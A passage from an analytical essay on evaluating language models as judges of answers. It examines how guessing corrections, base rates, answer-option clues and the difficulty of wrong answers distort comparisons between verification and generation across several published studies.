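| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |

MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options for MMLU questions. This lowered the chance level but evidently left more clues to the correct answer. In one biology question about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option is much longer than the other nine. In a chemistry question, the correct option is "0", the only one without a unit.

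A judge that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro has a corrected score of 0.44 if the tester sets chance at 10%, but 0.15 if the tester sets it at 41%, which is what Chandak and colleagues' model scored with the question hidden. The lower corrected score is probably too harsh for most judges, because they trained that model specifically to find clues in the answer options. The same model scored 23% when they only prompted it. A model that can exploit the options when the question is hidden also may not do so when it can read the question.

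Evidence on whether reasoning helps models find these clues is mixed. Raman and colleagues showed 27 models only the options and let them reason. Every reasoning model beat every conventional one, by an average of about 13 points. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning on 400 legal questions, using newer models including GPT-5.6. More reasoning helped when the question was visible but made no measurable difference when it was hidden. The reasoning models in the earlier comparison may have had other advantages over the conventional ones, or the legal options may have contained fewer clues that reasoning could uncover.

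### Matching written answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the answer options. In answer matching, a model writes a free-form answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. Unlike a judge without a reference, the second model does not need to solve the question.

In a test of the method, Qwen2.5-7B answered the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Scott's π measured how well several ways of grading agreed with the program's results, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching reached 0.97 with a matcher of only 1.7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 as a matcher but 0.72 as a judge without the reference answer. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26, mostly because the model picked correct options for problems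 it couldn't solve when it had to write the answer.

In another test, the model gave a separate verdict on each option and had to accept the correct one and reject all the others. It scored about 50%, almost the same as the 52% of problems it solved in free form, but agreement between the two was only 0.43 because the model often succeeded on different problems in the two formats. A raw gap close to zero therefore doesn't mean that a model can judge exactly the questions it can answer.

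For questions with ordinary-language answers, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20 points across models. These results cover only questions that have a single correct answer and are specific enough to answer without options. This restriction left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, with fewer from subjects such as law and history.

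Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3 models scored far higher on MMLU-Pro when choosing from the list of options than when writing answers or judging each option separately. Even the 32-billion-parameter model reached only around 60% on the last two tasks. They conclude, correctly, that choosing is the easier task. But when options are judged separately, a question counts as correct only if every verdict is right, which is very demanding with ten options. If the evidence for each option is independent, a judge with a *d'* of about 2.65 meets this standard 60% of the time at best, but would pick the right one of ten options 84% of the time. Much of the gap between choosing and judging separately could therefore arise even if the model's sensitivity were the same in both formats.

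### Solving first and matching afterwards

A model can take any of these tests by working out its own answer, then looking for it among the options or comparing it with the proposed answer. If it does, its score on either format mainly measures how well it answers questions, so neither format isolates the ability to judge answers.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and can judge answers only by comparing them with its own. If a list of options doesn't include its wrong answers, it finds the correct option 60% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it scores 80% on pairs and 70% on four options. If it judges other people's answers one at a time, it accepts 60% of the correct ones and rejects nearly all the wrong ones, so it scores about 80% on a pool with equal numbers of each. The correction for guessing converts all three scores to about 0.60, because this model either knows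 the answer or guesses, as the correction assumes.

Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses when given answer options, typically because they solved the problem first and, if no option matched their answer, tried again or went through the options. On the chemistry question whose correct option was "0", Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 and chose 3.2 as the closest option.

Raman and colleagues tested how far this strategy could explain multiple-choice scores. They took each model's free-form accuracy on 15 benchmarks, added what it would gain by guessing on the questions it got wrong, and compared the total with its score when it could reason about the options. Nearly every model scored higher than this total. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 points from having the options, while guessing among four options can never add more than 25. When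 a reasoning model was right with the options but wrong without them, it had picked the option closest to its free-form answer in only about 23% of cases. Strict grading of rounding in free-form answers may have widened the gap somewhat, but solving the question and matching the answer to an option clearly didn't explain all of it. The extra points could come from judging the options on their merits or from clues in their wording, and this comparison alone can't show which.

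Changing the number of options can help show whether a model weighs each option or solves the problem first. A judge that weighs each option should do worse on a longer list. At *d'* = 1, its accuracy falls from 49% with five options to 32% with eleven. The accuracy of a model that solves the problem first should barely change. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found no significant difference between five and eleven options for GPT-4o and the Llama models on school mathematics, while Google's Gemma did up to 22 points better with five. This fits the idea that stronger models solve such problems before choosing, although a judge with a high *d'* would also lose little accuracy.

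Answer options can even make a question harder to solve. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models did better on questions about story characters' beliefs without the options, because the models had been searching for reasons to support one option instead of following the story. Qwen3-8B without reasoning did worse when the options were removed, falling from 55.7% to 51.0%.

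The clearest way to rule out solving and matching is to test a model's judgment on questions it almost never answers correctly in free form. Any success beyond guessing must then come from the proposed answers, provided the model does worse when the question is hidden. Davidson and colleagues found evidence of this kind when they showed that models could verify invented facts but could barely produce any.

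### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare formats, a tester should use the same questions, correct and wrong answers, and allowance for reasoning in each. The judge should give each answer a separate numerical score. The tester can calculate from these scores how often the judge would be right on single answers, pairs and longer lists, without assuming that the scores for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves or are equally spread out. The tester should set the threshold for yes-or-no verdicts using a different set of answers, to avoid mistaking a poor threshold for poor sensitivity.

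The tester can then show the judge the actual lists of options. If the judge picks the correct option more often than its separate scores predict, the difference is what it gained from seeing the options together. Repeating the test with the questions hidden would show how much of its score the judge could have obtained from the wording of the options alone.

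## How the share of correct answers moves accuracy

Even when a tester holds the questions, the wrong answers and the allowance for reasoning fixed, a yes-or-no score still depends on how many of the judged answers are correct. A judge can be right in two ways, by accepting a correct answer or by rejecting a wrong one. If a share *p* of the pool is correct, the first happens on a share *pa* of the pool and the second on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), so

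accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

A judge's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on correct answers, *a*, and its accuracy on wrong ones, 1 − *f*, weighted by the share of each kind of answer. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, its accuracy is 0.6 + 0.3*p*, where *p* is the share of answers that are correct. The same judge can therefore score anything from 60% to 90%, depending on *p*.

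| Base rate | Judge's accuracy | Always giving the commoner verdict | Raw gap on the model's own answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.80 | +0.46 |

The last column varies more than the accuracy does because *p* enters it twice, as the base rate and as the generation accuracy that the tester subtracts:

raw gap = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) − *p* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) − *p*(1 − *a*)

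The raw gap is the share of the pool made up of wrong answers that the judge rejects (the first term on the right) minus the share made up of correct answers that it rejects (the second term). Out of 100 answers at a base rate of 0.9, the judge rejects 6 wrong ones and 9 correct ones, for a gap of −3 points. At a base rate of 0.2, it rejects 48 wrong ones and 2 correct ones, for a gap of +46. The gap is zero when *p* equals (1 − *f*)/[(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)], which is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, for this judge, and negative when *p* is higher. For any judge with fixed rates that sometimes rejects correct answers, the gap becomes negative at some base rate below 100%.

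The accuracy of a judge that accepts every answer equals the share of correct answers, so its raw gap is zero at every base rate. A negative gap on a model's own answers therefore means that the judge would have made fewer mistakes by accepting them all, but it doesn't show that judging is harder than answering.

A positive gap can mean just as little. A coin flip has a raw gap of 0.5 − *p*, which is positive for every model that is right less than half the time. A judge that rejects everything has a raw gap of 1 − 2*p*, twice the coin's. The imaginary judge is more accurate than both accepting everything and rejecting everything only when the base rate lies between about 0.31 and 0.86. Its verdicts are still informative outside that range. For example, at a base rate of 0.2, 36% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 20% of all answers.

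### Judging other models' answers in 2023

The same formula applies when a judge assesses answers from other models, but the base rate is then those models' accuracy, not the judge's. Kim and colleagues (2024) compared answering and judging in this way in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*. In December 2023 they gave 905 trivia questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and the open model Vicuna-13b, and graded the answers by hand. The first three models then judged the other models' answers without seeing the reference answers. The researchers concluded that the models judged worse than they answered.

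The table compares their results with the score of a judge that always gives each pool's more common verdict. The percentages in the column headings are the shares of correct answers. These base rates are approximate because the researchers left out verdicts of "I don't know" and any that stayed at "partially correct" after a second look.

| Judge | GPT-4's answers (88%) | GPT-3.5's answers (79%) | PaLM-2's answers (66%) | Vicuna's answers (46%) | Average | Trivial judge's average |
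| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | – | 77% | 33% | 62% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | – | 88% | 87% | 64% | 80% | 66% |
| PaLM-2 | 79% | 79% | – | 52% | 70% | 74% |
| Trivial judge | 88% | 79% | 66% | 54% | | |

Subtracting each model's answering accuracy from its average accuracy as a judge gives a gap of −17 points for GPT-3.5, −8 for GPT-4 and +4 for PaLM-2. PaLM-2's average is below the trivial judge's, yet by this measure it looks like the only model that judges better than it answers. GPT-4 was the only judge to beat the trivial one on every pool, but its gap is negative because it answered 88% of the questions correctly.

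GPT-3.5 judged Vicuna's answers with 33% accuracy. It would have scored higher by guessing at random, by always calling the answers correct, or by always calling them incorrect, so ignorance cannot explain the result. Part of the reason may be that the models and the human graders followed different rules. Vicuna often followed its answer with new questions. The human graders ignored these additions if the right answer came first, but the models graded by rubrics they wrote themselves.

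Oh and colleagues also counted the four kinds of verdict on questions the judge had answered correctly itself. We can use these counts to calculate both rates for each judge, and then use the formula to find the accuracy it would have on a pool of mostly wrong answers.

| Judge | *a* | *f* | Base rate | Accuracy | Accepting everything | Accuracy at a base rate of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
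| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

The three accuracies are almost the same, but the judges are not. PaLM-2 accepted 91% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones, so it barely told them apart, and a pool with mostly correct answers hid this. (Its counts add up to slightly more verdicts than its reported answering accuracy allows, so its rates are approximate.)

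The acceptance rates also cast doubt on a second finding. On questions that the judge had answered incorrectly but another model had answered correctly, PaLM-2 still accepted the correct answer 89% of the time, GPT-4 78% and GPT-3.5 73%. The researchers call this paradoxical because the models seemed to judge correctly what they did not know. A simpler explanation for PaLM-2's result is that it accepted nearly every answer.

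The main conclusion is better supported. Guessing raises a judging score far more than a free-form answering score, yet two of the three models still scored lower at judging than at answering. Even on questions they had answered correctly, all three gave the wrong verdict more than a fifth of the time. When judging, these models evidently failed to use some of the information they could use when answering, but the size of the gap between the two scores is a poor measure of how much. The models are also several generations old.

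### Facts that a model can verify before it can produce them

A tester who chooses the base rate can prevent differences between pools from distorting the comparison. Davidson and colleagues imagine a user who proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. They write α for the probability that the proposal is wrong, and their verification score is accuracy at a base rate of 1 − α. They set α to 0.5 in their experiments, which makes the score the average of *a* and 1 − *f*, known as balanced accuracy.

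One of their own results shows how much the share of true statements affects accuracy. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini from low to medium, it accepted more true statements (91%, up from 71%) and rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%). With equal numbers of each, its accuracy rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. If 90% of the statements had been true, it would have risen from 69% to 86%. If 90% had been false, it would have fallen from 56% to 48%. Whether more reasoning makes this model a better judge therefore depends on how many of the statements its users propose are true.

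For the main experiments, the researchers invented 150 facts so that they could control what each model had seen. The facts fell into six categories, such as politics and medicine. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and trained eight open models on them: a small and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The training text contained only statements. In the tests, the models had to supply the answer, confirm the true answer or reject a false one. For verification, the researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that always agreeing would not raise a model's score. They also asked control questions about real drugs and diseases to check that the models had not begun to associate Hoibalbali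 with every illness.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with further training, and sooner in larger models, but it never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text, fell steadily and did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. Part of this difference comes from the scales, since a model that has forgotten everything scores 0 on generation and 0.5 on balanced accuracy. But verification levelled off higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts. Guessing would give every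 model 0.5, so the models must have retained some knowledge.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training text with new ones. The models began producing the new answers but still confirmed the old ones too. Commercial models showed a milder version of this effect with American song charts. When asked whether a song held a certain position in a given week, they were worse at rejecting the song that had held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

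The researchers could not control the training data of the commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 in three sizes each, so they used facts that receive different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They describe three stages. When a fact has very little coverage, a model can neither produce nor verify it. With more coverage, the model can verify the fact but not reliably produce it, and with enough, it can do both. The S&P 500 values reached the third stage earliest, and the lottery numbers never fully reached it.

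### A correction that lowers the ceiling

Davidson and colleagues subtract the larger of α and 1 − α from verification accuracy, because a judge could score that much by always giving the more common verdict. If 10% of proposals are wrong, a judge must be more than 90% accurate to get a positive score.

Subtracting 0.5 from judging accuracy lowers the chance score to zero, but it also lowers the maximum from 1 to 0.5, while generation accuracy can still reach 1. A model that generated and judged every answer correctly would therefore have a corrected gap of −0.5. The standard correction for guessing also divides by the remaining range, which restores the maximum to 1. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the rescaled score is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

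At other values of α, neither version gives a judge a stable score. If we subtract the score from always giving the more common verdict, the imaginary judge gets −0.03 at a base rate of 0.9, +0.25 at 0.5 and −0.14 at 0.2, even though its two rates stay the same.

The researchers say they use the corrected score to characterise the gap, but the gaps they report are uncorrected. They note this in their tables for the commercial models. The training curves must also show uncorrected scores, because the researchers describe the gap closing as both abilities reach their maximum, and a corrected score cannot exceed 0.5. The next table applies both versions of the correction to their averages over share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, at low reasoning effort.

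| Model | Generation | Balanced accuracy | Raw gap | Gap after subtracting 0.5 | Gap after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
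| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.19 | −0.02 |

The raw gap is positive for every model, but subtracting 0.5 makes it negative for every model. After rescaling, it nearly disappears for every model except Nano. The researchers conclude from the raw gaps that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap between generation and verification. But a model that knows a share *w* of the facts and guesses the rest has a raw gap of (1 − *w*)/2, so a smaller model that knows less has a larger gap. If *w* is set to generation accuracy, this formula is within 0.02 of the raw gap for every model except Nano. Distillation clearly reduces what the models know, but these averages are not evidence that it harms generation more than verification.

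Nano has the largest raw gap of the six and the worst verification score, 0.39. It refused many requests to produce a fact but none to verify one. Guessing would give a verification score of 0.5, so random verdicts don't explain Nano's result, although the researchers describe its verification as random. Nano may have misread questions that asked whether a statement was incorrect.

An average over all the facts can also hide a real gap on some of them. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.84, so the gap between judging and producing is +0.34 on raw scores, −0.16 after subtracting 0.5 and +0.18 after rescaling. Only the rescaled gap follows the three stages the researchers describe, in which the gap starts near zero, opens and then closes again. The raw gap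 is largest, at about 0.5, when a model has learned none of the facts.

The choice of metric may also explain a disagreement with earlier work. Song and colleagues found no gap for a Qwen-2 model on a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model had seen those facts often enough for the gap to close, which is possible. But Song and colleagues measured selection gain, which is zero for a judge that guesses, so their results don't include the 0.5 accuracy that a judge can get by guessing.

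### When the candidates are the model's own

Davidson and colleagues define a second measure for a model that judges its own answers, where α is the model's error rate (one minus its generation accuracy). They use α to weight the two kinds of verdict, then subtract generation accuracy, without correcting for guessing. The result is the raw gap on the model's own answers. They add that, with several samples per question, this gap measures how much the judge improves on the generator.

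This measure cannot show how much a judge improves a model's answers, because it can give a high score to a judge that rejects everything. Such a judge is right whenever the model is wrong, so it scores 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of the model's answers that are correct. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the score is +0.80, even though a judge that approves nothing cannot improve any answers. A judge that accepts everything is equally useless but scores zero. The imaginary judge would score +0.46 on answers from a model that is right 20% of the time, but the answers it accepts are only 16 percentage points more accurate than the model's answers overall (36% against 20%). The paper's experiments use the other measure, so this flaw doesn't affect their results.

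### A theorem built on an equal mix

The base rate also matters in a theoretical argument that generation is harder than verification. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a language model which cannot tell valid statements from errors must produce errors. Their verification test draws half of its items from valid training text and half at random from the set of plausible errors. The judge is the language model itself, but nobody asks it for a verdict. It counts as accepting a statement if it would write that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem, in its simplest form, is

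generation error ≥ 2 × (test error) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

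The factor of 2 comes from the test's equal mix of correct answers and errors. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. If the model accepts an error, its probability of writing that error is above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the error's share of the test. The accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error.

The share of rejected valid statements in the test is half their share in the training text, so doubling the test share gives the training share. A calibrated model gives all the statements it rejects, valid or not, about the same total probability as the training text does. Therejected valid statements can receive a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest must go to errors.

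In terms of the two rates, the test error on an equal mix is half of (1 − *a*) + *f*, and doubling it removes the half:

generation error ≥ (1 − *a*) + *f* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

This version no longer depends on the mix. If 90% of the test items were valid, the test error would be 0.9(1 − *a*) + 0.1*f*, and the largest multiplier that always works would fall from 2 to about 1.1. The multiplier also depends on the number of possible errors. For multiple-choice questions with *C* options and one correct answer, the theorem uses the lowest test error that any model of the same type could reach, and the multiplier is 2(1 − 1/*C*), which is 1.8 for ten options and 1 for two.

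Ignoring small terms, a model with a test error of 25% can be right at most 50% of the time when it writes answers. Its test accuracy is 75%, so the theorem guarantees a raw gap of at least 25 points. Correcting for guessing lowers the test score to 50%, the same as the model's maximum when writing. The theorem thus allows a corrected gap of zero, and five of the six commercial models came close to that. The agreement may be a coincidence, because those models gave verdicts in words, faced different wrong answers and had further training. The theorem applies mainly to models fresh from pretraining, since later training can make a model less calibrated or teach it to say "I don't know".

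Birthdays show how much the mix can change the result. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and, when it has to name a date, gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. With 364 possible errors, the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the model rejects every date. On the equal mix, it is wrong half the time. By the theorem, its generation error is then at least 99.7%, which matches the true figure of 364/365. The raw gap is about 50 points. If the model judged its own guesses by the same rule, it would reject them all and be right 99.7% of the time, for a raw gap of more than 99 points.

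## Which wrong answers the judge is shown

Reweighting a judge's two rates to a different base rate corrects for the share of answers that are wrong, but not for how hard the wrong answers are to spot, because that changes the false positive rate itself. Suppose the imaginary judge accepts 90% of correct answers on every pool, but accepts 10% of careless slips, 40% of ordinary errors and 70% of subtle ones. The table gives its accuracy on pools that each contain only one kind of wrong answer.

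| Base rate | Careless slips (*f* = 0.1) | Ordinary errors (*f* = 0.4) | Subtle errors (*f* = 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Reweighting changes which row of the table applies, but not which column. Balanced accuracy doesn't solve this problem either, because it equals the accuracy in the middle row, which ranges from 0.60 to 0.90 across the columns.

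Most pools contain a mixture of kinds of wrong answer. If half are slips and half are subtle errors, the judge accepts 40% overall, the same share as in a pool of ordinary errors. A tester who has labelled the two kinds can work out the acceptance rate for any other mixture of them, but not for a kind of error that the pool lacks.

### Easy and hard options in a comparison with people

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024), whose title the trivia study by Oh and colleagues echoes, shows how much the choice of wrong answers can change a score. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarisation, reading comprehension and common sense. The models wrote responses, which crowd workers marked as acceptable or not. The models also had to pick the human-written reference response from a set of candidates. The workers did the same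 picking task, and also marked the reference responses to provide a human score for writing.

The researchers hypothesized that if a person and a model write equally well, the person will be clearly better at tests of understanding, such as picking the right response. They counted a dataset as support if a model wrote at least as well as people but picked responses less accurately. At least one of the two models met this condition on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both did on 7.

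The hypothesis doesn't require a model to judge worse than it writes. A model that wrote acceptable responses 85% of the time and picked the right one 90% of the time would support it if people scored 80% at writing and 95% at picking. In one of the paper's side experiments, GPT-4 had to write text under precise constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as its third word. It was often better at checking whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them.

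An appendix to the preprint *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) describes how the researchers built wrong options at three levels of difficulty for two of the datasets, which had none ready-made. One was XSUM, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. For XSUM, an easy wrong option was the reference summary of a different article. For a moderately hard one, the researchers replaced up to two names or other entities in the correct summary with random ones from the training data. For a hard one, they swapped up to two entities in the article itself for others of the same type from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version.

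GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong options were easy, and 19% of the time when they were hard. Its ability to write summaries was the same in both tests, so subtracting its writing score from its picking score would have given a result 81 points lower with the hard options.

Whether 19% is worse than guessing depends on the number of options. Chance is 25% with four options, 20% with five and about 17% with six. With 500 examples per task, a guesser's score would have a standard deviation of slightly under 2 percentage points, so 19% would be clearly below chance with four options or fewer, but hard to distinguish from chance with five or six.

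If the score was below chance, GPT-4 may have preferred the style of the wrong summaries, because GPT-4 had written the hard ones and people had written the correct summaries. In another part of the study, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones because they were longer, more elegant or more informative. A judge with the same preference would tend to choose the wrong summary. But the workers' accuracy stayed high with hard options, so any such preference did not mislead them.

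In the image experiments, the judge had to choose which of two images matched a caption, so chance was 50%. Midjourney, an image generator, made the images, and separate models, CLIP and OpenCLIP, judged them. An easy wrong image was a successful picture for another caption. A hard one was made from the same caption but contained a mistake that people could identify. The table compares Midjourney's success rate on four sets of captions with the accuracy of the OpenCLIP version that the researchers feature in their main results. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

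| Captions | Midjourney succeeds | OpenCLIP, easy | OpenCLIP, hard | Gap, easy | Gap, equal mix | Gap, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 85 | 100 | 63 | +15 | −3 | −22 |
| PaintSkill | 80 | 100 | 71 | +19 | +5 | −10 |
| T2I-CompBench | 71 | 100 | 69 | +29 | +13 | −2 |
| DrawBench | 63 | 100 | 69 | +37 | +22 | +6 |

OpenCLIP's headline scores in the paper are the plain averages of its easy and hard scores. On that equal mix, judging beats generating on three of the four sets. It would have won on all four with only easy images, but on just one with only hard images. Even that one lead depends on guessing, since correcting OpenCLIP's 69% on pairs for chance gives 38%, well below Midjourney's 63%. West and colleagues still count the image results as support for their hypothesis. This is consistent with the hypothesis's wording, because people picked the right image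 at least 93% of the time on the same mix.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would surely do better on the same items. The changes within each experiment are still informative because the wrong options alone caused them.

### Replacing a model's own mistakes

Jiang and colleagues found almost no selection gain when models chose among their own answers. In a further experiment, they made the wrong answers easier to recognize. For trivia questions, they replaced each wrong answer with the correct answer to some other question. For school mathematics, they multiplied or divided each wrong result by 100. They left the correct answers unchanged, so the base rate and the score from a random pick stayed the same.

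Judging scores rose, and on trivia they exceeded generation accuracy by a large margin. In mathematics, judging improved relative to generation for every model tested this way. The models could therefore follow the instructions and choose one of several candidates, so trouble with the format cannot fully explain their poor results when the wrong answers were their own.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether the models recognised correct answers. If a question asks for a city and the replacement answer is a painter's name, a judge can reject it without knowing which city is right. Scaling a result by 100 can also produce absurd values, such as $1,000 for an hour of babysitting. Rejecting these answers shows that a judge can check an answer's type or size, but this would not help it choose between two plausible cities.

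A simple calculation shows why a model's own errors could be so much harder to reject. Suppose that several wrong answers to a question occur to a model, and that it writes down the most convincing one. It then judges that answer using the same evidence. If it would accept any single wrong answer with probability 0.4, and its reactions to different answers are independent, it rejects the most convincing of *k* answers only if it would have rejected them all. The false positive rate on its own errors is therefore

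1 − 0.6^*k*

The rate is 78% with three wrong answers to choose from and over 99% with ten. It rises because the model, in writing its answer, has already filtered out the wrong answers it would reject, even though the judge is no worse at assessing a randomly chosen one.

This is an extreme case, because a model that works through the problem again when it judges gains some new evidence, which weakens the effect. But Lu and colleagues found that false positives were a problem when models judged their own answers.

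### Hard problems, strong writers and strong judges

Testers can measure these effects without constructing wrong answers if they take them from real models. *Variation in Verification* tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both writer and judge, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning. Each model wrote 64 answers to each problem. The judges saw eight of them, four correct and four wrong where possible, and reasoned about each one before giving a verdict. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the writers' average success rate on it.

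Problem difficulty mainly affected the true positive rate. Judges accepted more correct answers as the problems got easier, but the number of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. This is probably because judges often solve the problem first and then compare answers, so on hard problems they reject correct answers that disagree with their own wrong ones. In one example, two people have identical bags of five coloured balls. The first moves a random ball to the second's bag, then the second moves a random ball to the first's bag, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up the same. A small model correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed that two of the six possible draws would work but still insisted that the probability was 1/5.

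The writer's ability mattered more for wrong answers. To compare writers fairly, the researchers kept only problems that every writer had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each writer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The judge and the stronger writer are from the same model family, and shared blind spots may explain part of the rise. However, the researchers found the same overall pattern for nearly all judges and in all three subjects. Judges mostly accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and this rate increased only slightly with the writer's ability.

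One pair of solutions suggests why judges accept errors from strong writers. The problem asks for the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B listed the possible cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the one with an odd sum, and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right probability, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, the only even prime, but made no other mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, although it had just solved the problem correctly itself. A judge that looks for contradictions will miss an error if the rest of the solution is consistent with it.

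When a stronger writer supplies the answers, fewer of them are wrong and the wrong ones are harder to spot. The first change can raise the judge's accuracy while the second lowers it, so accuracy may fall only slightly even when the judge misses a much larger share of the errors. Suppose the weaker writer is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. With the rejection rates above, the judge catches about two in three of the weaker writer's errors and one in six of the stronger one's. Its accuracy is then 79% on the weaker writer's answers and 75% on the stronger one's, while its balanced accuracy falls from 0.79 to about 0.54.

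The judge's own ability to solve problems also mattered, but how much depended on the problems' difficulty and subject. On problems of medium difficulty, which the writers solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's success rate as a writer. On hard problems, with success rates of 10% to 30%, it levelled off at around 0.65 in mathematics and hardly rose at all in the other two subjects. Judges that solved over 90% of the easy problems still differed widely in how well they judged them.

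On hard language-reasoning problems, balanced accuracy even fell below 0.5. The researchers explain this by the same habit of solving first and comparing afterwards. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. A wrong answer from the writer matches the judge's choice half the time, so the judge rejects only half of the wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy is 0.25. More generally, with *C* options and wrong choices spread evenly, it is

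½ × (*C* − 2)/(*C* − 1)

This gives 0.33 for four options and 0.44 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 for free-form answers, where two wrong answers are rarely the same. The same lack of knowledge therefore lowers a judge's score more when there are fewer possible wrong answers.

Most of the judges in the study were models without extended reasoning, but two were versions of Qwen3 that reason at length. Like the other judges, these two accepted more correct answers on easier problems, but unlike them, they also rejected more wrong ones. They still caught fewer errors from stronger writers, although the decline was smaller. The results cannot show how today's largest models would do, but they give no reason to assume that the rate at which a judge catches one writer's errors will hold for another's.

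### Matching the pool to the claim

A test of whether a model can improve by filtering its own output should use a pool of that model's own answers, sampled as they would be in use. Jiang and colleagues chose their pool for this reason. They point out that a model might never write the reference answer, which West and colleagues asked models to find. Filtering only selects among answers the model produces, so the ability to recognize other correct answers or reject other mistakes would not improve its output.

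A pool of each model's own wrong answers is less suitable for comparing judges, because each model takes a different test. A stronger model has to find subtler errors, so it can score lower than a weaker model even if it would judge any shared set of answers better. The stronger model also makes fewer errors to test it on. If a model is right on 90 of 100 questions, the tester has ten wrong answers, and an estimate of a false positive rate near 0.4 has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. *Variation in Verification* takes many samples per question and keeps a fixed number of wrong ones, which provides more wrong answers, but those from the same question tend to share the same mistake.

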